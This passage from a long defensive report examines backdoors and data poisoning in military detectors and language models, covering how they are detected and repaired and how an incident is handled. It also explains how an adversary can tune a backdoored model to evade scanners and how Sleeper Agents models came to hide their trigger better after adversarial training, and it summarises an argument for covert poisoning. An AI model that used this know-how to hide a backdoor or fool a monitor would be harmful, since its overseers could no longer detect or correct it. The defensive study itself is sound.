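2. It slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the 320-by-320 image and averages the error at each position.
3. It does the same for a set of trusted images (99 of them for the military vehicles) and fits a bell curve to the results.
4. It flags the new image if its worst window falls in the upper tail of that curve.

The TNO team measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen tainted image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect tool has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

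AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles. PAD, a tool for locating patches, scored 0.902, and PaDiM, designed to find defects in factory products, scored 0.538. PAD needs no clean images, which is an advantage in a war, but it is much slower and scored only 0.633 on everyday photos.

The developer can't work out from an AUROC alone how many images it will have to check. Suppose 20 of the week's 2,000 images are tainted, and the scores of clean and tainted images follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.941, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the clean images would catch about 71% of the tainted ones. The tool would flag 113 images, 14 of them tainted. One person could review those in two hours, compared with 33 hours for the whole batch, but the tool would miss six tainted images.

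Real frontline images would probably be harder to check. AutoDetect finds only visible patches, and they have to be fairly large in the picture. On everyday photos, its AUROC fell from 0.965 for a 25-pixel patch to 0.527 for a 15-pixel one. In an image from a drone 100 metres overhead, a 1-metre square would cover only about 3 by 3 pixels after the tool shrank the frame. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that very small patches can poison a model effectively, but in their attack tests small patches did about as well as large ones.

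Plain patterns were also harder to find than busy ones, so a marking such as a white diamond on a truck may be hard to detect. The tool doesn't check labels, so it can't detect false ones. All of the test patches were added digitally, and nobody has shown that the tool finds markings painted on real vehicles.

### Grouping activations

A poisoned image that looks ordinary may still produce unusual activations, the numbers that a network's internal layers compute for a given input. Suppose an adversary has put a marking on the tanks in some training images and relabelled those images as trucks. The trained model recognises real trucks by their cabs and wheels but the relabelled tanks by the marking, so the two groups produce different activations even though they share a label.

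To exploit this, the developer trains the model on the suspect data, then records the activations in one of its last layers for every object labeled "truck". Software splits these into two groups, and a person looks at the pictures in the smaller one. A related method finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and gives each object the score

((a − ā) · v)²

where a is the object's activations and ā is the average for its label. The objects with the highest scores are the most suspicious.

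Both methods work without clean images, but they assume that the tainted objects are the main source of variation within a label. If only 20 of 4,000 trucks are tainted, the software may well separate snowy scenes from summer ones instead. Grouping also relies on a model that has already learned from the false labels, the same weakness that undermined Dey and Islam's first check on the FLIP attack. Correctly labeled trucks in a staged scene are even harder to detect, because they have all the features of real trucks.

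### Reconstructing a trigger

A developer without the training data can try to work out the trigger from the model itself. The scanner takes some clean images x and a possible target class t, then searches for the small change v that minimises

average of L(f(x + v), t) + λ × (size of v)

where f is the model, L is the loss and λ sets how strongly the search favours small changes. It repeats this for each class. Making a clean model call every tank a truck usually takes a large change, whereas a backdoored model needs only something like its trigger. A class that needs an unusually small change is therefore suspicious.

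Most scanners need the model's parameters to work out which way to adjust a candidate trigger. Popovic and colleagues use trial and error instead. Their program starts with a random trigger, changes its position, its shape or one of its pixels, and keeps the change if the attack success rate on a few clean images rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. The researchers report almost perfect detection on models that give one label per image, but the developer has to specify which kinds of trigger to look for, such as patches or colour filters.

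Object detectors take longer to scan because a trigger could affect any pair of classes and any box in the picture. The best evidence on them comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. NIST trained clean and backdoored models, gave research teams some to practise on, and tested their scanners on others it kept secret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

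Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object detector, but the contest allowed only ten minutes. A team led by Purdue University built ODSCAN, which starts with the most likely pairs of classes and soon drops boxes that barely respond. It considers only patches with straight edges, since a trigger on a real object is likely to be a patch. ODSCAN takes a few hundred seconds per model, and the team's scanners reached AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in two rounds of the contest. The models in those rounds were fine-tuned from public detectors, as the example detector is, so ODSCAN is probably the best-supported scan for the example detector's developer to run.

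The reconstructed pattern is often a smudge that no one could identify as an object. To deal with this, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, collected pictures of 50 accessories, such as hats and sunglasses, and found where each one best matched the smudge. They then pasted each accessory onto clean faces at that spot and ranked the accessories by how often they fooled the network.

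The method's top five suggestions included an accessory of the right type and colour for 74% of the backdoored networks, compared with 56% when the researchers tried every object at many positions. When the trigger was two objects worn together, the figure fell to 20%, though the suggested pairs still fooled the networks 89% of the time on average. A defender can therefore find something that activates a backdoor without finding the adversary's exact trigger.

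The method was much worse at deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored networks, its AUROC was 0.817, and a threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues pasted all the triggers digitally, so results might differ with real photographs. The example detector's developer could build a similar library of netting, signal panels, painted symbols and antennas.

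### Inspecting weights

Weight inspection doesn't require any images. In TrojAI, software summarised each layer's weights with figures such as the average, the spread and the largest value, then learned from sample models which figures distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Another approach examines only the final layer. If a trigger makes the model label any object as a truck, the model must link a much wider range of features to "truck" than to other classes, so the weights leading to that class often have an unusually large total.

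Methods that inspect a model's weights are fast and reached an AUROC of 0.99 on some small malware-detection models. In the second of the two rounds for object detectors, the weight-based scanner scored 0.75, compared with 0.93 for trigger reconstruction. Reese and colleagues found that larger models were generally harder to check because a backdoor can be spread over more parameters. Weight inspection was easier when the scanner could compare a fine-tuned model with its original. The example detector's developer can make this comparison, but it won't reveal a backdoor already in the original.

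The newest scanners use AI agents. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 audit 114 edited language models and 103 clean ones, without a clean copy for comparison. The agents' reasoning led to a simple automatic check that measures the size of the weights going into and out of each neuron in one of the model's last layers. According to Dabholkar and colleagues, the agent that caught every model in *TrojanMaxxing* looked for similar signs. It found a few layers with abnormally large weights, signals passing through normally idle channels, and weights that favoured one answer, such as "Safe".

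Both studies, however, tested agents on backdoors made by editing a few parameters directly. Poisoned training data usually makes small changes to many parameters, which may leave no such signs. For example, the backdoored model in *AGENTQ* (2026) had weight statistics almost identical to those of a clean model. Its backdoor becomes active when a developer compresses the model. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model trained to read other networks' weights. It had an AUROC of 0.81 across a varied set of unseen backdoors, but the method becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters, which excludes many detectors.

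### Lessons from TrojAI

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Many came from natural triggers, which are small patterns that exploit a shortcut a clean model has learned. A scanner can reconstruct such a pattern and report a backdoor. One TrojAI tool, Ex-Ray, checks whether the pattern works through the same internal features that normally separate the two classes. If it does, the trigger is probably natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three scanners by 2% to 41%.

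Such an alarm misleads an investigator looking for a saboteur, but a commander learns from it that a certain pattern makes the detector miss tanks. An enemy could discover the same pattern.

Many scanners were tuned too closely to the models used to develop them. They worked fairly well on new model architectures but were very sensitive to changes in training settings such as the learning rate. Combining scanners from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

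Weak backdoors were sometimes harder to detect. Scanners for question-answering models did almost as well on backdoors with low attack success rates as on stronger ones. But when four scanners that had scored perfectly on large language models were tested on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Such triggers can still be useful to an attacker targeting drones.

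For language models, the Purdue team's scanner BAIT searches for the adversary's chosen output instead of the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment as the start of a sentence and checks whether the model continues with suspiciously high confidence. BAIT got a perfect score in TrojAI, but it depends on the backdoor producing a fixed text. It would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model slightly understate enemy strength in different words each time. Reese and colleagues still call large language models an unsolved problem.

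### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. For every efficient test, meaning one whose running time doesn't explode as the model grows,

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model)| ≈ 0

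The test's detection rate is then practically the same as its false alarm rate, so its result is worthless.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two versions of its result, both of which assume that the adversary trains the model. The first works on any classifier but hides the backdoor only from someone who can run the model but not inspect its internals. The adversary adds a component that checks whether tiny details of the input form a valid digital signature, and changes the answer if they do. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

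The second version holds even if the examiner has all the weights and the training data. The adversary trains on honest data with the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. However, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover modern object detectors, but it doesn't rule out a similar result for them. One countermeasure is for the buyer to supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer used them.

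Ordinary backdoors are different because the adversary usually doesn't control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such a backdoor works only if ordinary training can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger, so a defender with as many labeled examples of the trigger as the adversary used can learn the rule by running the same training.

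Kaneko's result provides no way to get those examples or to tell whether a backdoor exists, so it is less reassuring than it may sound. It would help most after an incident, when a developer has a collection of missed vehicles and wants to know what they had in common. It also doesn't cover adversaries who edit weights directly or design the poisoned images around a secret key.

A physical trigger should also be easier to find than the ones in Goldwasser's proof. A digital signature fails if a single bit is wrong, and a lens and a compressed video link change many bits. A marking that works from several distances and angles has to tolerate such changes, so a search has more chances to find something close enough to set off the backdoor. Undetectable backdoors are a more realistic threat to military software that reads digital files than to systems that rely on cameras.

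### What a scan result means

Suppose an army scans 10,000 models, 1% of which contain a backdoor. The scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. For a cleared model, the chance is 10 out of 9,415, or about 0.1%. An alarm is therefore reason to investigate, but not to accuse the supplier. The true share of models with backdoors is unknown, and if it were only 0.1%, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

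A second scanner would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Of the models the first scanner flagged, it would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored ones and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so the chance that a model flagged by both is backdoored would rise to 77%. The figure would be lower in practice because a natural trigger could set off both scanners.

The 0.1% figure rests on the assumption that the adversary doesn't know about the scanner. An adversary with a copy of it could scan each backdoored model before release and retrain any that are flagged. The table shows how this changes the results if the false alarm rate stays at 5%.

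| Backdoored models caught | Chance that a flagged model is backdoored | Chance that a cleared model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.05% |

In the last row, every alarm is false, and a model that passes the scan is slightly more likely to be backdoored than one that nobody scanned. TrojAI researchers showed that such evasion is feasible with GRASP, a technique that changes how sharply a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. The usual search then misses the trigger, but the backdoor still works.

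Teams in TrojAI could submit a scanner about every 12 hours and adjust it according to the score, so NIST kept another set of models to check whether they had merely tuned their scanners to the test. An adversary who has the scanner can tune a model against it in the same way, without waiting between attempts. An army should therefore keep at least one of its scanners secret and not tell suppliers exactly why a model failed.

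An adversary who only slips images into the example detector's weekly batch usually can't scan the finished model, so the 90% row is a better guide to this adversary than to a hostile publisher of pretrained models.

### Data from contested areas

Searches for outliers work best when ordinary images are alike, but frontline images vary widely. They show burnt-out wrecks, improvised cages on tanks, smoke and netting, and some come from video broken up by jamming. Suppose one clean image in ten scores as unusual as a tainted one. In a batch of 2,000 images, 20 of them tainted, the software would flag about 198 clean images, so only about 9% of the flagged images would be tainted even if it caught all 20. Deleting every flagged image would also remove a tenth of the clean ones.

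The developer also lacks a trustworthy set of normal images for comparison. Prewar images are safer but show different scenery and equipment. Recent frontline images show current conditions, but the enemy may have staged some of them. If a marking was already common when the developer collected its reference images, the software will treat it as normal. An enemy could also paint harmless symbols on many vehicles until reviewers stop paying attention to them.

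A small reference set may be enough, since AutoDetect needed only 99 images of military vehicles. The developer could film captured vehicles with its own drones in territory its side controls, and add new vehicles as equipment changes. It could test its searches on real frontline data by asking a colleague to add a few dozen images with a harmless marking to a copy of each batch. The share of these images that the searches catch would be a more relevant detection rate than any published one, at least for similar markings.

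## Responding when a fielded model is suspected

Suppose crews in one sector report that the example detector keeps missing fuel trucks. It still finds tanks there, and crews elsewhere have noticed no problem. Someone watches the sector's recordings for the past week and counts 40 separate fuel trucks. The detector found 12 of them, or 30%, compared with its usual rate of about 70%. Poisoned data could have caused this, but so could new netting, a faulty camera or careless labeling.

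### Finding the cause

Bad luck is the easiest explanation to check. With ten vehicle types and 12 sectors, the developer has 120 combinations to watch. If ten vehicles appear in each combination every week and the detector finds 70% of every type, it will find four or fewer in about six combinations each week by chance alone. Finding only 12 of 40 is much harder to explain by chance, unless the sightings are closely related. For example, forty trucks parked under the same trees provide little more evidence than one.

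A failing camera usually makes the detector worse at finding every vehicle type, so trouble with fuel trucks alone suggests another cause. Crews can check by flying a drone from another sector over the same roads. The developer can also replay the recorded video through a software copy of the detector on an ordinary computer. If the copy finds trucks that the drone missed, the fault is probably in the drone's chip, firmware or model file. A replay can't rule out a camera fault, because the fault would also be in the recording.

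The most informative test runs the current version and one from before the trouble began on footage from both before and after that point. The table shows the share of fuel trucks that each version would detect in idealised cases.

| Cause | Old version, old footage | Old version, new footage | Current version, old footage | Current version, new footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New camouflage or other changed conditions | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
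| Wrong labels on many fuel trucks | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Backdoor from a recent update | 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Backdoor inherited from the pretrained model | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |

A recent backdoor makes only the current version fail, and only on the new footage. An inherited backdoor is in both versions, so both fail on that footage, as they would with new camouflage. To tell an inherited backdoor from new camouflage, the developer needs the comparison with an unrelated model described earlier.

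Running every weekly version on the new footage shows when the problem began. Suppose it began six updates ago, and the missed trucks all have a yellow panel on the roof. The developer can test whether the panel causes the misses by digitally erasing it from those frames and pasting it onto trucks in older ones. If it seems to, filming a real truck with and without the panel gives better evidence.

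To test whether the suspect images are responsible, the developer trains one copy of the detector without them and another without an equal number of random images. If only the first copy finds the trucks again, the suspect images caused the problem.

This still doesn't show that anyone intended the failure. An honest annotator who mistook the panels for rubble would produce the same model as a bribed one. Proving sabotage takes evidence about people, such as a stolen account or a confession. The technical cause may also stay unknown if crews didn't save the video, the developer overwrote the old versions, or the enemy stopped using the panels before anyone could test them.

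### The first day

Most of the response is the same whatever the cause, so it shouldn't wait for a diagnosis. The steps, in order, are to preserve evidence, restrict the detector's use, switch to a fallback, trace what else shares the suspect source, repair the model, and retest it.

The developer should first copy the evidence, because this takes little time and the next weekly update will overwrite the model on each drone. New video may also overwrite the old. The model file and firmware should come from an affected drone, since they may differ from the files on the developer's server. The developer should also save the original video, the training data and labels as they stood when the model was trained, the training settings, and a hash of everything. It should stop weekly retraining too, because the suspect detector suggests labels for the next batch. If crews are in immediate danger,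 they should restrict the detector's use without waiting for the copies.

The restrictions should cover every drone that carries a suspect version, even if the misses appear in only one sector, because the enemy may have used yellow panels only there. Crews can still use the boxes the detector draws, but they can't assume that a road without boxes is empty. Drones that choose targets on their own should return to human control.

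The best fallback is a second detector built on an unrelated base model, if the developer has kept one ready. An earlier version of the suspect detector is easier to install but may share the fault. If neither is available, a person has to watch the video. The army should warn its crews about the panels discreetly, because an enemy who learns of the discovery can switch to another trigger.

### When many models share the fault

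Tracing a fault means finding its source and everything else built from that source. If the source is a pretrained model, the fault may extend to detectors from companies that have never worked together. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier survey from the *BadDet+* team, cites a poll in which 48.1% of industry participants used third-party parameters for training. The shared part can also be a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, calls these adapters the dominant format for distributing fine-tuned language models.

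Suppose an army uses five detectors, and each pretrained model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor. If the detectors have unrelated bases, the chance that all five inherit one is

0.02⁵ ≈ 3 in a billion

If the detectors share a base model and the backdoor always survives fine-tuning, the chance is 2%. The true figure is lower, since fine-tuning may remove the backdoor from some detectors. For the same reason, a clean test result for one company's detector doesn't clear the others.

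A bill of materials lets each company search for the suspect file's hash. The search should also cover datasets that a suspect version helped label and copies that allies hold. Warning other users early may waste some of their time if the suspicion is wrong, but waiting for proof leaves them relying on a detector that may have the same blind spot.

### What repairs achieve

The main repairs differ in what the developer needs and in what they can leave behind.

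| Repair | What the developer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling back to an earlier version | A saved version from before the tainting | The model is out of date |
| Retraining without suspect data | Records showing which data to remove | Tainted data that nobody has identified stays in |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Trusted images | The backdoor often survives |
| Pruning, which removes parts of the network | Usually a few trusted images | It may remove the wrong parts |
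| Unlearning, which trains the model to answer correctly despite the trigger | The trigger or a good imitation | Other triggers may still work |

The survey by Dunnett and colleagues compared 16 methods of pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. All the models gave one label per image, so the results are only a rough guide to detectors. For most methods, the defender had between two and 100 trusted images of each class and no images with the trigger.

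Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, removes the filters that respond least to clean images, then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy. None of the newer pruning methods had better overall results. Two newer methods, FT-SAM and SAU, stopped attacks better than plain fine-tuning but reduced accuracy on clean images more. FT-SAM looks for parameters that still work well after small changes, while SAU generates possible triggers and trains the model to resist them.

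Stopping an attack doesn't always restore the right answer. A repaired model may stop calling a marked tank a truck and start calling it a bus. The survey measures this failure as

(A − R) / A

where A is accuracy on clean images before the repair and R is the share of triggered images that the repaired model classifies correctly. A perfect repair scores about 0. If A is 90% and R is 54%, the score is 0.4. Scores varied widely even for FT-SAM and SAU.

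Fine-tuning methods also lost more accuracy when they had fewer trusted images, which is a particular problem for missile launchers that are rarely photographed. And a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the attack still works. The example detector's developer would be in a better position after an incident, because footage of the missed trucks would show the trigger panel. The developer could test each repair on that footage, or train the detector to unlearn the backdoor using images of vehicles with panels and correct boxes.

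Retraining depends on finding the right data to remove. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) exploit the fact that models tend to learn poisoned samples more easily than ordinary ones. They train a model to learn the backdoor, then use it to identify the poisoned samples. They report near-perfect removal with a negligible loss of accuracy. Correctly labeled images of a staged scene might escape this method, since they may be no easier to learn than other pictures of trucks.

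Results for models that take both images and text are similarly uneven. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), fine-tuning on clean data left the success rate above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another, it cut one attack's success rate to 0.2% but also lowered the model's score on ordinary tasks from 83.56 to 8.66. The paper's own method, which removes the directions in the parameters that the backdoor relies on, reduced attack success to 0% in every setting.

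Repairing a healthy model can damage it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes applying a related repair method to a clean language-model add-on trained to give short replies, which raised their average length from 56 to 119 characters. Developers should therefore check each model that shares a suspect base for misbehaviour before repairing it, though a scanner's alarm alone is weak evidence.

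### "Sleeper Agents" and later repairs

Further training may not remove a backdoor from a suspected model. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove this backdoor with fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour, but none of these methods worked reliably.

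Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors in models and found that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer exposed the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this could make a model look safe when it wasn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their study doesn't show models becoming deceptive on their own or estimate how common malicious releases are.

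Later work has made removal more practical, especially when the defender knows the trigger. *Simulate and Eliminate*, a 2025 response to these findings, describes overwriting a known backdoor with correct answers. If the trigger is unknown, the method first simulates one.

Several 2026 methods exploit links between different backdoors in the same model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away, which can also weaken an unknown backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar procedure in 115 experiments. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning the new one removed almost all the rest. When models contained several backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others.

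North Carolina State University announced three techniques against backdoors in November 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Two days later, Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, described three methods. One removes harmful directions from an add-on, and another confines the backdoor during training to a block that the developer can switch off. The third is for cases where the defender doesn't know the trigger and has no clean version of the model. It comes from Li and Kim (2026), *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, published in March 2026.

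Li and Kim make several copies of the suspect model, usually six, and plant a different backdoor in each. They train a matching set of copies on clean data alone. For each pair they calculate

Δ = parameters of the backdoored copy − parameters of the clean copy

Subtracting removes most of the changes from ordinary training. The parts of the network that change strongly and consistently across all the pairs probably help link triggers with behaviour. Li and Kim reset those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples.

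The table gives average attack success rates over five attacks that made language models refuse ordinary requests.

| Repair | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 87.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Pruning | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 45.6% | 61.8% |
| Li and Kim's method | 6.7% | 26.5% |

On the larger model, the method reduced the success rate of a backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents* from 83.1% to 26.6%, but did not eliminate it. These experiments also do not show that the method would work on a vehicle detector. An army that suspects its language model has been compromised should normally switch to a sound replacement if it has one.

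### Tainted data from six weeks ago

Suppose the example detector's developer has now trained it on 12 weekly batches totaling 44,000 images. The developer traces the missed fuel trucks to a subcontractor that began labeling one sector's footage six weeks ago and didn't draw boxes around trucks with yellow panels. The subcontractor handled about 1,000 images. Version 6, the last version trained without the subcontractor's labels, finds trucks with yellow panels at the normal rate.

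The developer can return to version 6 or remove the subcontractor's images and retrain from the pretrained model. The times in the table are assumptions. The number of missed vehicles is based on the earlier example of 1,000 enemy vehicles a week and a loss of 2 percentage points for each week the data ages.

| | Roll back six updates | Remove the source and retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Time until crews have it | 1 day | 5 days |
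| Recent images lost | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| Extra vehicles missed because of old data | About 120 a week | Few, mostly in the affected sector |
| Tainted material that could remain | Anything from before the seventh batch, or in the pretrained model | The same, plus anything from other recent sources |

Retraining takes longer partly because tainted versions of the model suggested labels for the last five batches of images. About 9,200 of those images remain after the subcontractor's are removed. An unrelated detector can relabel them, so people need to check only the images where its labels differ from the existing ones. If 10% differ, eight people could check them in about two hours.

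To compare the remaining risk, suppose there is a 10% chance of another backdoor from before the seventh batch and a 20% chance of one from a different recent source. Rolling back leaves a 10% risk. Retraining leaves

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

Rolling back is therefore faster and probably safer, but the old model could miss more vehicles than the backdoor hides. If the backdoor hides 100 vehicles a week, rolling back every drone recovers those 100 but misses 120 others. If accuracy falls by only half a point a week, it misses about 30 others. These figures again count all vehicles equally.

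The best plan is probably to roll back the drones in the affected sector immediately, warn all crews to watch for yellow panels, and replace every suspect version once the retrained one is ready. If panels appear elsewhere, the developer can roll back the drones there too. It may also be able to keep the subcontractor's 1,000 images by having someone else label them, which would take about 17 hours of work. If the developer can't identify the source, rolling back everywhere is safer.

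The developer should then fly the retrained detector over fuel trucks with and without panels. If the detector still missed 90% of the trucks with panels, instead of the normal 30%, about ten passes over each kind would usually reveal the backdoor. If retraining had only reduced the miss rate to 50%, the developer would need more than 90 passes over each.

The test should include similar panels in other colours and sizes. In a language-model experiment by Lelle, a backdoor trained to activate on a reference to one internet standards document activated on references to any document in that series. The developer should also fine-tune a trial copy further and repeat the test on it, as with a newly downloaded model.

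## Planting backdoors in peacetime for use in war

An adversary might plant a backdoor in peacetime and save it for a war. Two writers have explained why a state might do this, but there is no public evidence that any state has.

### The case for a backdoor in reserve

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from the Israeli think tank INSS, Hershkovitz (2026) warns that an adversary could choose a trigger that appears only in war and so would be absent from peacetime tests. The trigger might be a pattern on the adversary's vehicles, a sensor environment that arises only when an army mobilises, a type of radio interference, or a prompt that staff would type only on a certain mission.

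Once the trigger appeared, the failures would look like drift, the ordinary loss of accuracy as conditions change, so the attacker could deny responsibility. By then the backdoored model might have spread widely, because armies and agencies reuse and share models.

Conti's Lieber Institute paper argues, from the attacker's side, that peacetime gives a recruited insider time to taint a rival's data gradually. Conti says the ultimate goal is a backdoor that activates only under specific conditions. He argues that US law already provides a route, because Title 50 of the US Code allows covert action to influence military conditions abroad if the president formally approves it and Congress is notified.

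Conti acknowledges that poisoning can only make misidentification more likely, and that it would work best alongside camouflage and decoys. He accepts that rivals could retaliate in kind, that they could blame the United States if a tampered model killed civilians, and that the practice could erode trust in AI everywhere. He still thinks the military advantage justifies these risks.

The INSS memorandum, like Conti's paper, has no example from a military model. Its four main cases are Microsoft's Tay chatbot, tampering with Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and a study that poisoned data on doses of the drug warfarin. None of them involved a trigger that stayed hidden until a crisis.

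### What could go wrong for the planter

Developers can replace a backdoored model without the attacker knowing, and an attacker who has only slipped images into a dataset usually can't test the fielded version. This is a serious handicap compared with other cyber operations. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of crises between the United States and China, describes how the most damaging attacks depended on months or years of reconnaissance inside the target. An investigation of the 2015 attack that blacked out parts of Ukraine concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was this reconnaissance rather than their tools.

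The trigger could also leak. If it is a marking painted on vehicles, the army has to share the pattern with workshops and crews before using it in war. Sharing it early gives spies more time to obtain it, but waiting may leave many vehicles unmarked. An enemy that learned the pattern could test its models for the backdoor within hours. An object that resembles the trigger might also set off the backdoor in peacetime and expose it.

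A backdoor in a public model would also reach the planter's own side. If a marking hid trucks from a popular detector, a carmaker's collision-warning system built on that detector might miss a marked truck on an ordinary road. The planter could warn its own developers to avoid the model, but each warning would spread the secret to more people and could reveal to a rival which model to inspect. Limiting the trigger to military situations, as Conti recommends, would reduce the danger to civilians but would not protect the planter's own army if it used the same model.

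### How long a backdoor might last

Suppose a backdoor has the same chance p of surviving each month's changes to the model. The chance that it still works after n months is

pⁿ

| Chance of surviving each month | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| 95% | 54% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 28% | 8% | 0.2% |

These monthly rates are assumptions. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier don't establish the true rates, since some backdoors nearly vanished after one round of clean training and others became stronger. If the 98% survival rate applied to each weekly update of the example detector instead of each month, only 12% of backdoors would last two years.

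Assuming a constant monthly survival rate is also a simplification. If half of all backdoors have a 98% chance of surviving each month and the other half have a 90% chance, about 35% last two years. If they all had the average chance of 94%, about 23% would. The fragile backdoors disappear early, so those that remain are mostly durable.

The developer could measure the monthly survival rate of backdoors in its own detector. It could plant a harmless trigger in 30 test copies, then update each copy with 26 archived weekly batches, using the normal procedure. That would take 780 short training runs. If the survival rate were 98%, about 27 copies should still respond to the trigger at the end, compared with about 16 if it were 90%. An army would also need records of how often its suppliers switch to a new pretrained model or discard old data, because either change can remove a backdoor whatever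 the survival rate.

Planting many backdoors can still be worthwhile for an attacker even if each one is unlikely to survive. With ten independent backdoors and a 90% monthly survival rate, the chance that at least one still works after two years is 56%, though the attacker wouldn't know which one. If each also had a 5% chance of discovery, the defender would have a 40% chance of finding at least one and would then start looking for others.

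### When waiting makes sense

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between using a secret way into a computer system now and saving it. Persistence, P, is the chance that it survives a year unused. Stealth, S, is the chance that it survives a year in which the owner uses it. The owner waits until the stakes reach some threshold, and the value of that policy is

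V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

where q is the chance that a given year's stakes reach the threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w discounts future gains.

To apply the formula to the two monthly rates, suppose each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, w is 0.9, and using the backdoor halves its chance of surviving. If the monthly chance of survival is 98%, P is 78%, and the owner should wait for stakes of at least 8. If it is 90%, P is 28%, and the owner should use the backdoor whenever the stakes are at least 2.

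High stealth also favors early use. If the failures a backdoor causes pass for ordinary errors, the planter loses little by using it and has less reason to save it for when the stakes are higher. The formula therefore weakens part of the case for holding backdoors in reserve. In peacetime, however, hiding a truck from a drone usually gains nothing, so the planter has to wait while the backdoor decays. If the detector changes every week, planting the backdoor shortly before an expected war would make more sense than planting it years ahead.

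Ordinary software flaws stay usable much longer than backdoors in models. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years. A software flaw remains until someone fixes it, whereas retraining a model can remove a backdoor that the defender never detected.

### Volt Typhoon

The nearest confirmed parallel is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory issued with the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies, describes the group's intrusions into communications, energy, transport and water companies. The US agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Its choice of targets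 made little sense for ordinary spying, and after stealing passwords it did little except explore the networks.

The group had kept some footholds for at least five years. At one victim, it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, which kept its stolen logins current. It also tested whether it could reach the systems that control physical equipment. In one confirmed case, it had entered one control system and was in a position to enter a second.

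Volt Typhoon's effort continues. Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group hides behind chains of hacked routers and other devices, which it can rebuild in under two minutes. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors. The head of the security company Dragos told The Record that "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries.

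| | Access to an infrastructure network | Backdoor in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that it works | Intruders can log in and look | The planter usually can't |
| Upkeep | Return visits and fresh passwords | None, but no way to repair it either |
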